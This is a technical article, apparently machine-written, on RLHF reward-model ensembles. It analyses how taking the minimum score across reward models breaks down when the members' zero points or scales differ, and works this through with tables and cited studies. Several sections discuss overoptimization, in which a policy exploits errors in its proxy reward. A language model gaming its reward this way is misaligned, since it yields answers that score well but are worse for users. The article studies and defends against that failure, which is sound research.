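# Over-conservatism and reward-scale mismatch when taking the minimum over reward models

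## Reward models and the reasons for taking the minimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because having people judge every answer would cost far too much. Some of its scores are wrong, and training tends to exploit those errors. One proposed defence, worst-case optimization, is to train several reward models and credit each answer with the lowest score that any of them gives. If the models' scores have different zero points or spreads, the same model can always give the lowest score, so the others have no effect. Even when the scores are comparable, the minimum can be so pessimistic that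 the language model learns little.

### From comparisons to scores

The policy, π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y with probability π(y|x). A reward model R assigns the pair a number, R(x,y). Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) showed labelers four to nine responses to each prompt and asked them to rank the responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

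The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the comparisons:

P(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(R(x,y2) − R(x,y1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, a two-point gap 88%, and a four-point gap 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response people preferred and y⁻ is the other. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model orders correctly by two points and 2.13 for a pair that it orders wrongly by two points.

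The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same predicted preference as scores of 103 and 101, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the zero can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this shift as an offset C(x), which can be added to all the scores for prompt x without changing the fit. In practice, developers fix the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean score of the policy's own responses, because raw outputs can have arbitrary scale and offset and centering steadies training.

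### How the policy uses the score

Training does not simply maximize the reward. The usual objective is

maximize E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The weight β sets the price of that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which its developers trained it, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

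The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β).

Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − R/β. Writing R/β as log exp(R/β) and moving it into the denominator leaves the KL divergence between π and π*, minus the logarithm of Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities of π* sum to one. Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*.

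To see what β does, suppose the reference model produces response A 10% of the time and response B 90%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. The odds of A against B are 1 to 9 under the reference model, and the optimal policy multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
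| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

A one-point advantage has little effect when β is 10 and a very large effect when β is 0.1. The effect depends on the ratio of the gap to β, so doubling every gap between scores is the same as halving β. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every term and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels; Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. With a single reward model, the arbitrary zero therefore does no harm in fitting or training. Real training runs only approximate π*, mostly using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

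Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any training. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The distance from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. This takes more computation, since each answer requires generating n responses. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so with a single reward model, the zero point and unit of the reward scale don't matter.

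### Overoptimization

If the learned score is an imperfect proxy for quality, optimizing it far enough should eventually make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later tested it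 at n = 60,000. Because the gold model is also learned, the test cannot reveal errors that it shares with the smaller models.

In the simplest account of why optimization finds errors, a score is true quality plus independent noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any extra score is noise on average. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues point out that explaining the observed fall in quality requires something more, such as noise with a different distribution or another kind of error.

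More comparison data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the permitted KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by a factor of about 1.4 on that formula. A stronger KL penalty is also a limited remedy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference model, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that a policy should move away from the reference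 model when the improvement is certain enough. Applying that principle requires some way to tell which high scores are reliable.

### Several reward models, one effective reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The hope is that the models agree where the data constrains them and make different errors elsewhere, so that disagreement shows which scores to distrust. An ensemble also takes less compute to train than a larger reward model, because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning, while a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model.

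The policy can optimize only one number, the effective reward, so the k scores need a rule of combination. Coste and colleagues compared three:

- Mean: R_mean(x,y) = (1/k) Σ R_i(x,y)
- Worst-case optimization (WCO): R_WCO(x,y) = min over i of R_i(x,y)
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R_UWO(x,y) = R_mean(x,y) − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i(x,y) − R_mean(x,y))²

The last term of UWO is λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. For example, suppose three members score two responses, A and B. A is a sound answer, and B is a poor one that member 1 badly overrates.

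| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.88 |

The mean ranks B first because of one faulty score. WCO ranks A first by a wide margin, and member 2 is the binding member for both responses, meaning that its score sets the minimum. UWO also ranks A first, but narrowly, and at λ = 0.05 it would rank B first. WCO has no λ to set wrongly, which Coste and colleagues consider a major advantage.

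*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) interprets each rule as an assumption about how wrong the scores may be. Taking the mean assumes that uncertainty about the reward does not matter, while worst-case optimization (WCO) assumes that the lowest score in the ensemble is correct. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) lies between them and treats the uncertainty as roughly bell-shaped.

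### The argument for the minimum

Write R_true(x,y) for the reward that a response really deserves. The case for WCO then runs as follows.

1. For every response that the policy might produce, at least one member's score is no higher than R_true(x,y).
2. The minimum is no higher than any member's score.
3. So the minimum never exceeds R_true(x,y), and the policy gains nothing from the errors of members that score too high.

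In the table, member 1 could raise its score for B from 6 to 60 and the minimum would stay at 0.5, while the mean would jump from 2.5 to 20.5. The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. The first premise doesn't require any single member to be reliable throughout, since member 2 can give a low score to one bad response and member 3 to the next. But it has to hold for every response the policy can reach, and it fails wherever all the members make the same mistake, as they did in several cases that Eisenstein and colleagues describe.

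The premises imply that the policy's true reward is on average at least as high as its effective reward. Coste and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the first premise, that optimization will not lead to overoptimization. This does not quite follow, because effective reward can rise while true reward falls. Suppose one response has a true reward of 5 and a minimum score of 1, and another has a true reward of 3 and a minimum score of 2. A policy that moves from the first to the second gains one point of effective reward and loses two points of true reward, although the minimum overrates neither response. For WCO to rank responses well, the members' lowest scores have to underestimate true reward by similar amounts.

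The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that all members share a zero point and a unit with each other and with R_true. Without a shared scale, comparing two scores cannot show that one is too high. Bradley-Terry fitting does not guarantee such a scale, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum is meaningless if the members settle on different values of C(x). Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", avoid this problem because the labels fix the zero. Gao and colleagues recentered every reward model so that the initial policy scored 0 on average before they compared results across models, and they also rescaled the small models' scores. Coste and colleagues gave their members the same data and settings, which makes similar spreads plausible, but the pipeline they describe has no step for aligning zero points.

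They did anticipate the other weakness, warning directly after praising WCO for having nothing to tune that it can bring "a performance penalty due to its highly conservative nature". The minimum lowers the reward for sound responses as well as faulty ones, and an improvement raises the effective reward only if the lowest score rises. If four of five members score a new answer two points above the old one, but the fifth gives both answers the same score and that score is the lowest for each, the effective reward doesn't change.

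## Different offsets: when the minimum follows one model

A reward model's arbitrary zero point does no harm when only one model is used. When a developer takes the minimum over several models, their zero points affect which one the policy follows. If the zero points differ enough, the same model always gives the lowest score, and the policy follows only that model.

### Where an offset cancels and where it does not

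Suppose a developer adds an offset C(x) to every score that a member gives for prompt x. For a training pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

σ([R(x,y⁺) + C(x)] − [R(x,y⁻) + C(x)]) = σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)).

The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product of such terms, so it does not change either, whatever values C takes on different prompts. More comparisons would not help, because each new one has the same form. Accuracy on held-out pairs also depends only on differences in reward, so it can't reveal the offset.

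For the policy, take the optimal solution π* and divide its probability for one response by its probability for another. The normalizing constant Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π*(y|x)/π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] · exp([R_eff(x,y) − R_eff(x,y′)]/β),

where R_eff is the effective reward. An offset is therefore harmless if it leaves all differences in effective reward alone, as it does with a single model. With the mean, suppose member i has its own offset C_i(x). The effective reward then rises by (1/k) Σ C_i(x), which is the same number for every response to the prompt, so it cancels too.

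With the minimum, an offset shared by all members comes outside the minimum and cancels as before. If the offsets differ, the member that determines min over i of [R_i(x,y) + C_i(x)] can differ from the one that determines min over i of R_i(x,y). This can happen for some responses and not others, which changes the differences in effective reward between them. The median has the same weakness because it also depends on how the members' scores compare, and Eisenstein and colleagues call both "meaningless" when offsets differ.

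### A three-response example

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and two members score them R1 = (0, 2, 3) and R2 = (3, 2, 0). The members rank the responses in opposite orders. The table adds an offset C to member 2's scores and gives the optimal policy for β = 1 when the reference model is equally likely to produce each response.

| C | Member 2 with offset | Minimum | Minimum picks | Policy trained on the minimum | Mean picks |
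|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | b | (0.11, 0.79, 0.11) | b |
| +1 | (4, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | b | (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) | b |
| +3 | (6, 5, 3) | (0, 2, 3) | c | (0.04, 0.26, 0.71) | b |
| −3 | (0, −1, −3) | (0, −1, −3) | a | (0.71, 0.26, 0.04) | b |

With no offset, the minimum is highest for b, the compromise that neither member scores badly. At C = +3, the minimum equals R1, so the developer could delete member 2 without changing anything. At C = −3, it equals the shifted R2, and member 1 has no influence. The policy's most likely response moves from c to a, even though both versions of member 2 fit the comparison data equally well. A policy trained on the mean has probabilities of about (0.27, 0.45, 0.27) in every row.

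Smaller offsets also affect a trained policy, because it responds to the gaps between effective rewards. At C = +1, the probability of c has already more than doubled. Best-of-n sampling over these three responses uses only the order of the effective rewards, so it would keep choosing b for any C between −2 and +2.

### The condition for one member to bind everywhere

Write D(y) = R1(y) − R2(y) for the gap between the members' scores on response y. Member 1 sets the minimum for y when R1(y) ≤ R2(y) + C, which rearranges to C ≥ D(y). For member 1 to bind on every response, C has to clear the largest of these gaps:

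- Member 1 binds on every response when C ≥ max over y of [R1(y) − R2(y)].
- Member 2, with its offset, binds on every response when C ≤ min over y of [R1(y) − R2(y)].

In the example, D = (−3, 0, 3), so the thresholds are +3 and −3, and each member binds on some response only when the difference in offsets lies between them. At either threshold, the members tie on one response. With k members, member i binds everywhere when C_j − C_i ≥ max over y of [R_i(y) − R_j(y)] for every other member j. A language model can produce practically unlimited responses, so some string will usually break this condition. Training depends on whether it holds for the responses that the policy has a realistic chance of producing.

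The distance between the two thresholds is max D − min D, which measures how much the members disagree about differences between responses. If they agree closely, the window is narrow, and even a small offset makes the minimum follow one member for every response. This does little harm, because an offset distorts the ranking only where the members also disagree. If D is the same for every response, the members give identical rankings and identical gaps, so it doesn't matter which one the minimum follows.

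The offset does, however, weaken the protection WCO is supposed to provide. Suppose two members agree everywhere except that member 1 may overrate some bad response. If their zero points match, member 2's score becomes the minimum as soon as member 1 scores that response too high. If member 2's scores are shifted up by 10 points, member 1 can overrate the response by 10 points before member 2's score becomes the lower one. The minimum therefore fails to correct errors up to the size of the offset, and a developer who looks only at ordinary responses, on which the members agree, would see no sign of this weakness.

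The variance penalty in UWO isn't immune. For two members the variance is (D(y) − C)²/4. Expanding the square and dropping terms that are the same for every response turns the UWO reward into

(1/2 + λC/2) · R1(y) + (1/2 − λC/2) · R2(y) − λD(y)²/4.

With λ = 0.1, an offset of C = 3 changes the members' weights from 50:50 to 65:35. At λC = 1, member 2 has no weight outside the squared term. This effect grows gradually with C, whereas under the minimum a member can lose all influence at a finite offset, regardless of λ.

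### One offset for all prompts, or one for each

A global offset adds the same number to a member's scores on every prompt. It is easy to remove by scoring a common set of responses with each member and subtracting that member's average. The offset that the Bradley-Terry model does not determine, C(x), is more general. It can differ between prompts, so subtracting one average does not correct it.

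Suppose the same R1 and R2 apply to two prompts, but member 2's offset is +3 on the first and −3 on the second. Each member's average over all six scores is 5/3, so the zero points seem to match and global centring leaves the offsets in place. The minimum equals member 1 on the first prompt and picks c, but equals member 2 on the second and picks a. Across many prompts, the policy would learn from member 1 on some and member 2 on others, regardless of which is more reliable. A developer who checked how often each member binds would find an even split, which would look healthy.

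Removing such offsets requires a separate reference point for each prompt, such as the member's average score over several responses to that prompt. In the example, subtracting this average makes the minimum pick b on both prompts. The usual conventions for setting the zero point, such as giving human demonstrations or the initial policy an average score of 0, apply the same constant to all prompts, so they don't remove offsets that vary by prompt.

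### Evidence that members differ by offsets

Comparing two responses to the same prompt can separate offsets from real disagreement. Members that differ only by offsets will give different scores to each response but the same difference between the two scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ran this check on ten members built from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model. They trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, then attached nine more scoring layers (heads), froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten heads on the same data for half an epoch.

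The test data came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected response. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), gives the figures for an ensemble built the same way, with scores from 1 to 20. For each prompt, they computed the variance across the ten heads of both the accepted response's score and the accepted-minus-rejected difference. The table shows the mean over prompts, with the median in brackets. The last column shows the correlation across heads between the two responses' scores, calculated from these means by assuming that rejected responses' scores vary as much as accepted ones.

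| Dataset | Variance of raw scores | Variance of differences | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 (3.81) | 2.37 (1.38) | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 (4.53) | 0.80 (0.24) | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 (5.14) | 1.56 (0.85) | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 (4.44) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.99 |

If the heads made independent errors on each response and had no offsets, the variance of the difference would be about twice the raw variance, or roughly 8.4 on Chat and 9.4 on Reasoning. The measured values are 2.37 and 0.09. Most of the spread in raw scores, and nearly all of it on Reasoning, therefore comes from something each head adds to both responses, as an offset does.

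The 2025 paper stresses that the differences still vary, so the heads are not copies of one another shifted by constants. The companion paper acknowledges that offsets can explain part of the variation in raw scores. Both points hold, and WCO is vulnerable to the two together. Under a normal approximation using the mean variances, if one of two randomly chosen heads scores the accepted response lower, it also scores the rejected response lower about 75% of the time on Chat and 96% on Reasoning. Without offsets, and with independent errors, the figure would be 50%.

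The offsets may come from how the heads are built and trained. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights with no constant term, and its score is the weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers with which the frozen network represents the prompt and response. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss depends on how those numbers differ between the two responses. Training therefore does little to the part of a head that responds to what the two responses have in common, and that part can stay near its starting value. The two responses share a prompt, so an offset that arose this way would vary from prompt to prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan did not test this explanation, and their table doesn't show whether the offset is global or varies.

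These numbers may not apply to other ensembles. All ten heads use one frozen network and were trained only briefly, so they probably disagree less about the difference in reward between two responses than separately trained reward models would. A small variance in that difference may also mean that the two responses have almost the same internal representation, so any head would score them almost equally. The finding that offsets can be large compared with real disagreement is more reliable than any particular ratio.

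### Choosing a reference point

Researchers met the same problem in robot planning several years before reward-model ensembles became common for language models. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and inferred a probability distribution over possible true rewards. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum w·φ, where φ describes a course of action by its features and w gives their weights. The planner sampled candidates and chose the course of action with the best worst-case reward, which is WCO with sampled weights in place of trained ensemble members.

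In an appendix they point out that this can go wrong if the features have an arbitrary zero, and they conclude that "Rewards need a reference point". Suppose two actions have features φ1 and φ2, and we subtract φ2 from both. The second action now has reward 0 under every candidate, and the first has reward w·(φ1 − φ2). The first action's worst-case reward exceeds 0 only if every candidate gives it a higher reward than the second, so the planner chooses the second whenever the candidates rank the two differently. Subtracting φ1 instead would reverse the choice. Maximizing the expected reward avoids this, because the shift adds the same amount to both actions. They also prove that shifting the features in the training environment leaves the inferred distribution unchanged, just as an offset leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged.

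They tried three, in small grid worlds where the robot had to avoid a kind of terrain that the designer had forgotten:

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the starting position a reward of 0, so a robot that is very uncertain tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** Every candidate gives a reward of 0 to the average features that the robot would meet by following the designer's reward in the training environment.
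- **All other trajectories.** The planner subtracts from each candidate the logarithm of a normalizing constant, log ∫ exp(w·φ), which measures how much reward is available overall.

The training behaviour worked best in their preliminary comparison. They attributed this to the similarity between the training and test environments and expected the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as an alternative to maximizing the worst case. In the 2017 analysis, however, the worst case itself needs the baseline, and this is the point that applies to reward models.

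### Centring scores on the training pairs

For language models, Eisenstein and colleagues build the reference point into the training of each member. They add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss,

η · (R(x,y⁺) + R(x,y⁻))²,

averaged over the training pairs, with η a small positive number. (They print it with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, but it has to count against the objective to pull the sum towards zero.) If a member scores a pair at 7 and 5, subtracting 6 from both gives 1 and −1. The penalty falls from 144η to zero, and the gap of 2, which is all that the likelihood depends on, stays the same. For a prompt with one training pair, any positive η therefore settles the zero point at no cost to the fit. Members trained on the same pairs all place zero midway between the same two responses.

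When a prompt has several pairs, no single offset can bring every sum to zero. Suppose a member scores two good responses at 4 and 3 and two poor ones at 1 and 0, and the data compares only good with good and poor with poor. The best offset is −2, which leaves sums of 3 and −3. The member could reduce the penalty further by lowering both good scores and raising both poor scores by the same amount, without changing how well it fits either comparison. The penalty would then erase a real difference in quality, which is a reason to keep η small.

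The larger limitation is that the penalty acts only on training pairs. On a new prompt, the loss does not directly determine C(x), and the members' zero points agree only as far as the centring generalizes. Prompts were normally new to the reward models in one of the group's own tasks, a dialogue dataset where they trained the reward models on half of the examples and the policy on the other half. Even on a familiar prompt, the minimum can follow one member when the responses are new. If two members agree on the training pair but one scores everything the policy now writes 3 points higher, the penalty is already zero and the minimum can still follow the other member throughout. This gap is no longer arbitrary, however, because the higher-scoring member rates the new responses as a larger improvement over the old ones, and an ensemble should register that disagreement. Even with the penalty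 in place, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior to the other rules they tried, so unequal offsets are unlikely to be its only weakness.

### Centring implicit rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It solves the equation for the optimal policy backwards to get the reward for which a given policy π would be optimal:

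R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and DPO can ignore it. In an ensemble of DPO policies, each member's implicit reward omits its own β log Z(x), an offset that differs between members and prompts. These offsets correspond closely to the third reference point in *Inverse Reward Design*, the logarithm of a normalizing constant.

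This choice of zero works poorly for catching overrated responses. Suppose again that R1 = (0, 2, 3), with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, and that member 2 badly overrates a, with rewards (10, 2, 0). With these rewards on a common zero, the minimum is (0, 2, 0), which correctly picks b. Trained as DPO policies, member 1 gives the responses probabilities of about (0.04, 0.26, 0.71), while member 2 puts 99.96% on a and splits the rest between b and c. Because the reference model is uniform, the minimum of the implicit rewards ranks responses by the lower of the two probabilities, which is about 0.035 for a, 0.0003 for b and 0.00005 for c. After normalization, the combined policy chooses a 99% of the time. Overrating a lowers member 2's implicit rewards for b and c so much that they set the minimum for both.

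Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, put a centring step before the minimum. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into disjoint parts and trains one DPO-style policy π_i on each. For prompt x it then computes ζ_i(x), the average of log(π_i/π_ref) over the responses to x in the other members' data, and uses the effective reward

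β · min over i of [log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − ζ_i(x)].

(The printed formula multiplies the sum by the number of responses, but an average requires dividing by it.) Centring is justified because the zero of the true reward is also arbitrary, so we can choose it to make the true reward average 0 over the responses in the data. Each centred implicit reward then estimates the same quantity from the same zero. Substituting this effective reward into the equation for the optimal policy cancels both β and π_ref, and the combined policy is proportional to the minimum over i of π_i(y|x) · exp(−ζ_i(x)).

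In the example, suppose the data for the prompt contains b and c. Centring each member's rewards on its average for these two responses gives (−2.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (9, 1, −1). The minimum is (−2.5, −0.5, −1), and b wins again, with a probability of 57%. If the data also contained the overrated response a, member 2's average would rise from 1 to 4, its centred scores for b and c would fall to −2 and −4, and a would again have the highest minimum. Centring works only if the members score the responses used for the average sensibly.

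It also needs responses to average. The theory behind PEPO assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, in which the same prompt can recur across the members' data. A new prompt from a user has no recorded responses, so ζ_i(x) does not exist. The average can also be missing for training prompts. The dataset that Barla and colleagues used for their language models has one pair of responses per prompt, so unless a prompt recurs, the member that trained on it has no responses from other members' data to average.

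For their large-scale experiments they switched to a faster rule, which takes the minimum of the members' probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) and then normalizes. This rule has no ζ_i and so does no centring. The improvements over DPO that they report for it therefore don't test whether centring helps.

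## Different scales: when the minimum distorts what the models agree on

Members can score on different scales even when they share a zero point, so their scores are still not comparable. One member may score a good response one point above a bad one, while another scores it three points above. Taking the minimum then changes the sizes of the gaps between responses, even if all the members rank the responses identically.

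### Why scales differ

Unlike the offset, the scale affects the Bradley-Terry likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives each response a positive strength, e^R. Tripling every score cubes the strengths, so a gap of 1 between two scores becomes a gap of 3, and the predicted preference for the higher-scored response rises from 73% to 95%. If people prefer that response 73% of the time, a gap of 1 fits best.

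That argument holds only if each pair gets enough votes to reveal the 73%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response is usually compared with only one other, once. A pair on which people would split 73 to 27 then looks unanimous, and a flexible network can fit the single label by widening the gap between the two rewards.

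If a member orders all its training pairs correctly, the data are separable and no finite scale minimizes the loss. For two pairs with score gaps of 1 and 2, multiplying all the scores by c gives an average loss of 0.22 at c = 1, 0.026 at c = 3 and 0.00002 at c = 10. Logistic regression always behaves this way on separable data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

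The length of training then helps determine the scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), each pair's weight in the gradient is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and never reaches zero. In the simplest case, where one pair's gap follows its own gradient, the gap grows as the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 points.

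Regularization stops this growth, and stronger regularization stops it at a smaller gap. With a penalty of (μ/2) · gap² on a single pair, the gap settles at 1.6 when μ is 0.1 and at 3.4 when μ is 0.01. The centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues acts on the sum of the two scores, so it does not limit the gap. Model size should also affect the gap, since a larger network can fit more of its training pairs, especially when there are few of them. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), which deals with rating players, attributes some of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's errors on small datasets to severe overfitting.

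Label noise has the opposite effect and shrinks the reward gap. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a response that should win 95% of the time wins 77% of the time, and the best-fitting gap falls from about 3 to 1.2. The gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, no matter how strongly one response is preferred.

How a developer handles disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. One model learned from the majority vote and the other from every annotator's label. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the majority-vote model gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 0.79, while the model trained on every label gave its own higher-scoring response 0.67. Those probabilities correspond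 to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7, a nearly twofold difference in scale from the same annotations. The difference was much smaller on a second dataset, HelpSteer2 (0.75 against 0.72).

### Measured spreads

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The table shows six of the models, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

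| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.46 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.09 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.01 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | under 0.032 |

The two Skywork models share a developer and a base model, yet one has 3.4 times the spread of the other. Most single tokens make no sense as answers, so the ratios could differ for ordinary responses.

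Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found an even larger gap between models when scoring sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average absolute difference in score, by occupation, was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute this gap to scale and advise against comparing score margins across models. They also call the scale arbitrary, which is too strong for a model fitted only by Bradley-Terry, because rescaling its scores changes its fit. The term better describes ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on 19 criteria and combines them into one score.

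A common range does not guarantee a common scale either. *RewardVerse* (2026) plots the scores of six video reward models after mapping them to a range of 1 to 5. Scores from two of the models still bunch near the bottom, and two other models put many of their scores near the top.

Members trained on the same data with the same settings should have closer spreads than these public models.

### Two members that rank every response alike

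Suppose R1 = z and R2 = 3z, where z is a response's quality and zero is the average quality of the reference model's responses. The minimum is 3z when z is negative and z when z is positive, so it penalizes bad responses on R2's wider scale and rewards good ones on R1's narrower scale. The table shows five responses that the reference model produces equally often, with the optimal policies for β = 1.

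| z | R1 | R2 | Minimum | Mean | Policy trained on the minimum | Policy trained on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −6 | −6 | −4 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 24.4% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 66.2% | 86.5% |

Training on the minimum multiplies the odds of the z = 2 response against the z = 1 response by e ≈ 2.7, while training on the mean multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.4. For the z = −1 response against the z = −2 response, the factors are e³ ≈ 20 for the minimum and 7.4 for the mean. Training on the minimum therefore teaches the policy to avoid bad responses but does less than the mean to shift it from decent responses to very good ones, even though the members agree about which are better.

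Halving β would fix this example, raising the probability of the best response to 87%. But the right correction depends on the ratio of the scales, and halving β would overshoot on a hard prompt where every plausible response has z below zero. There, the minimum with β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of z = −1 against z = −2 by about 400. An offset also moves the point where the binding member changes. If R2 is 3z + C, the members tie at z = −C/2.

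The distortion grows with the ratio between the widest and narrowest score spreads in the ensemble. If an ensemble included ArmoRM, with its zero point aligned to the other models', an improvement of one standard deviation on the single-token test would raise ArmoRM's score by at most 0.032 points. Where ArmoRM gave the lowest score, that improvement would raise a response's odds by about 3% at β = 1.

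Best-of-n is unaffected as long as the members rank every response alike, because the minimum then gives the same ranking and selects the same response as the mean or either member alone. When the members disagree about the ranking, the difference in scale can change which response is selected. Suppose member 1 scores a sound response 2 and member 2 scores it 6, while member 1 overrates a bad response at 3. Member 2 scores the bad response 3.3, which is only 1.1 in member 1's units. The minimum is 3 for the bad response and 2 for the sound one, so best-of-n picks the bad one. On a common scale, member 2's score would lower the bad response's minimum to 1.1, and best-of-n would pick the sound response, whose minimum would still be 2.

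### Helpfulness and safety in different units

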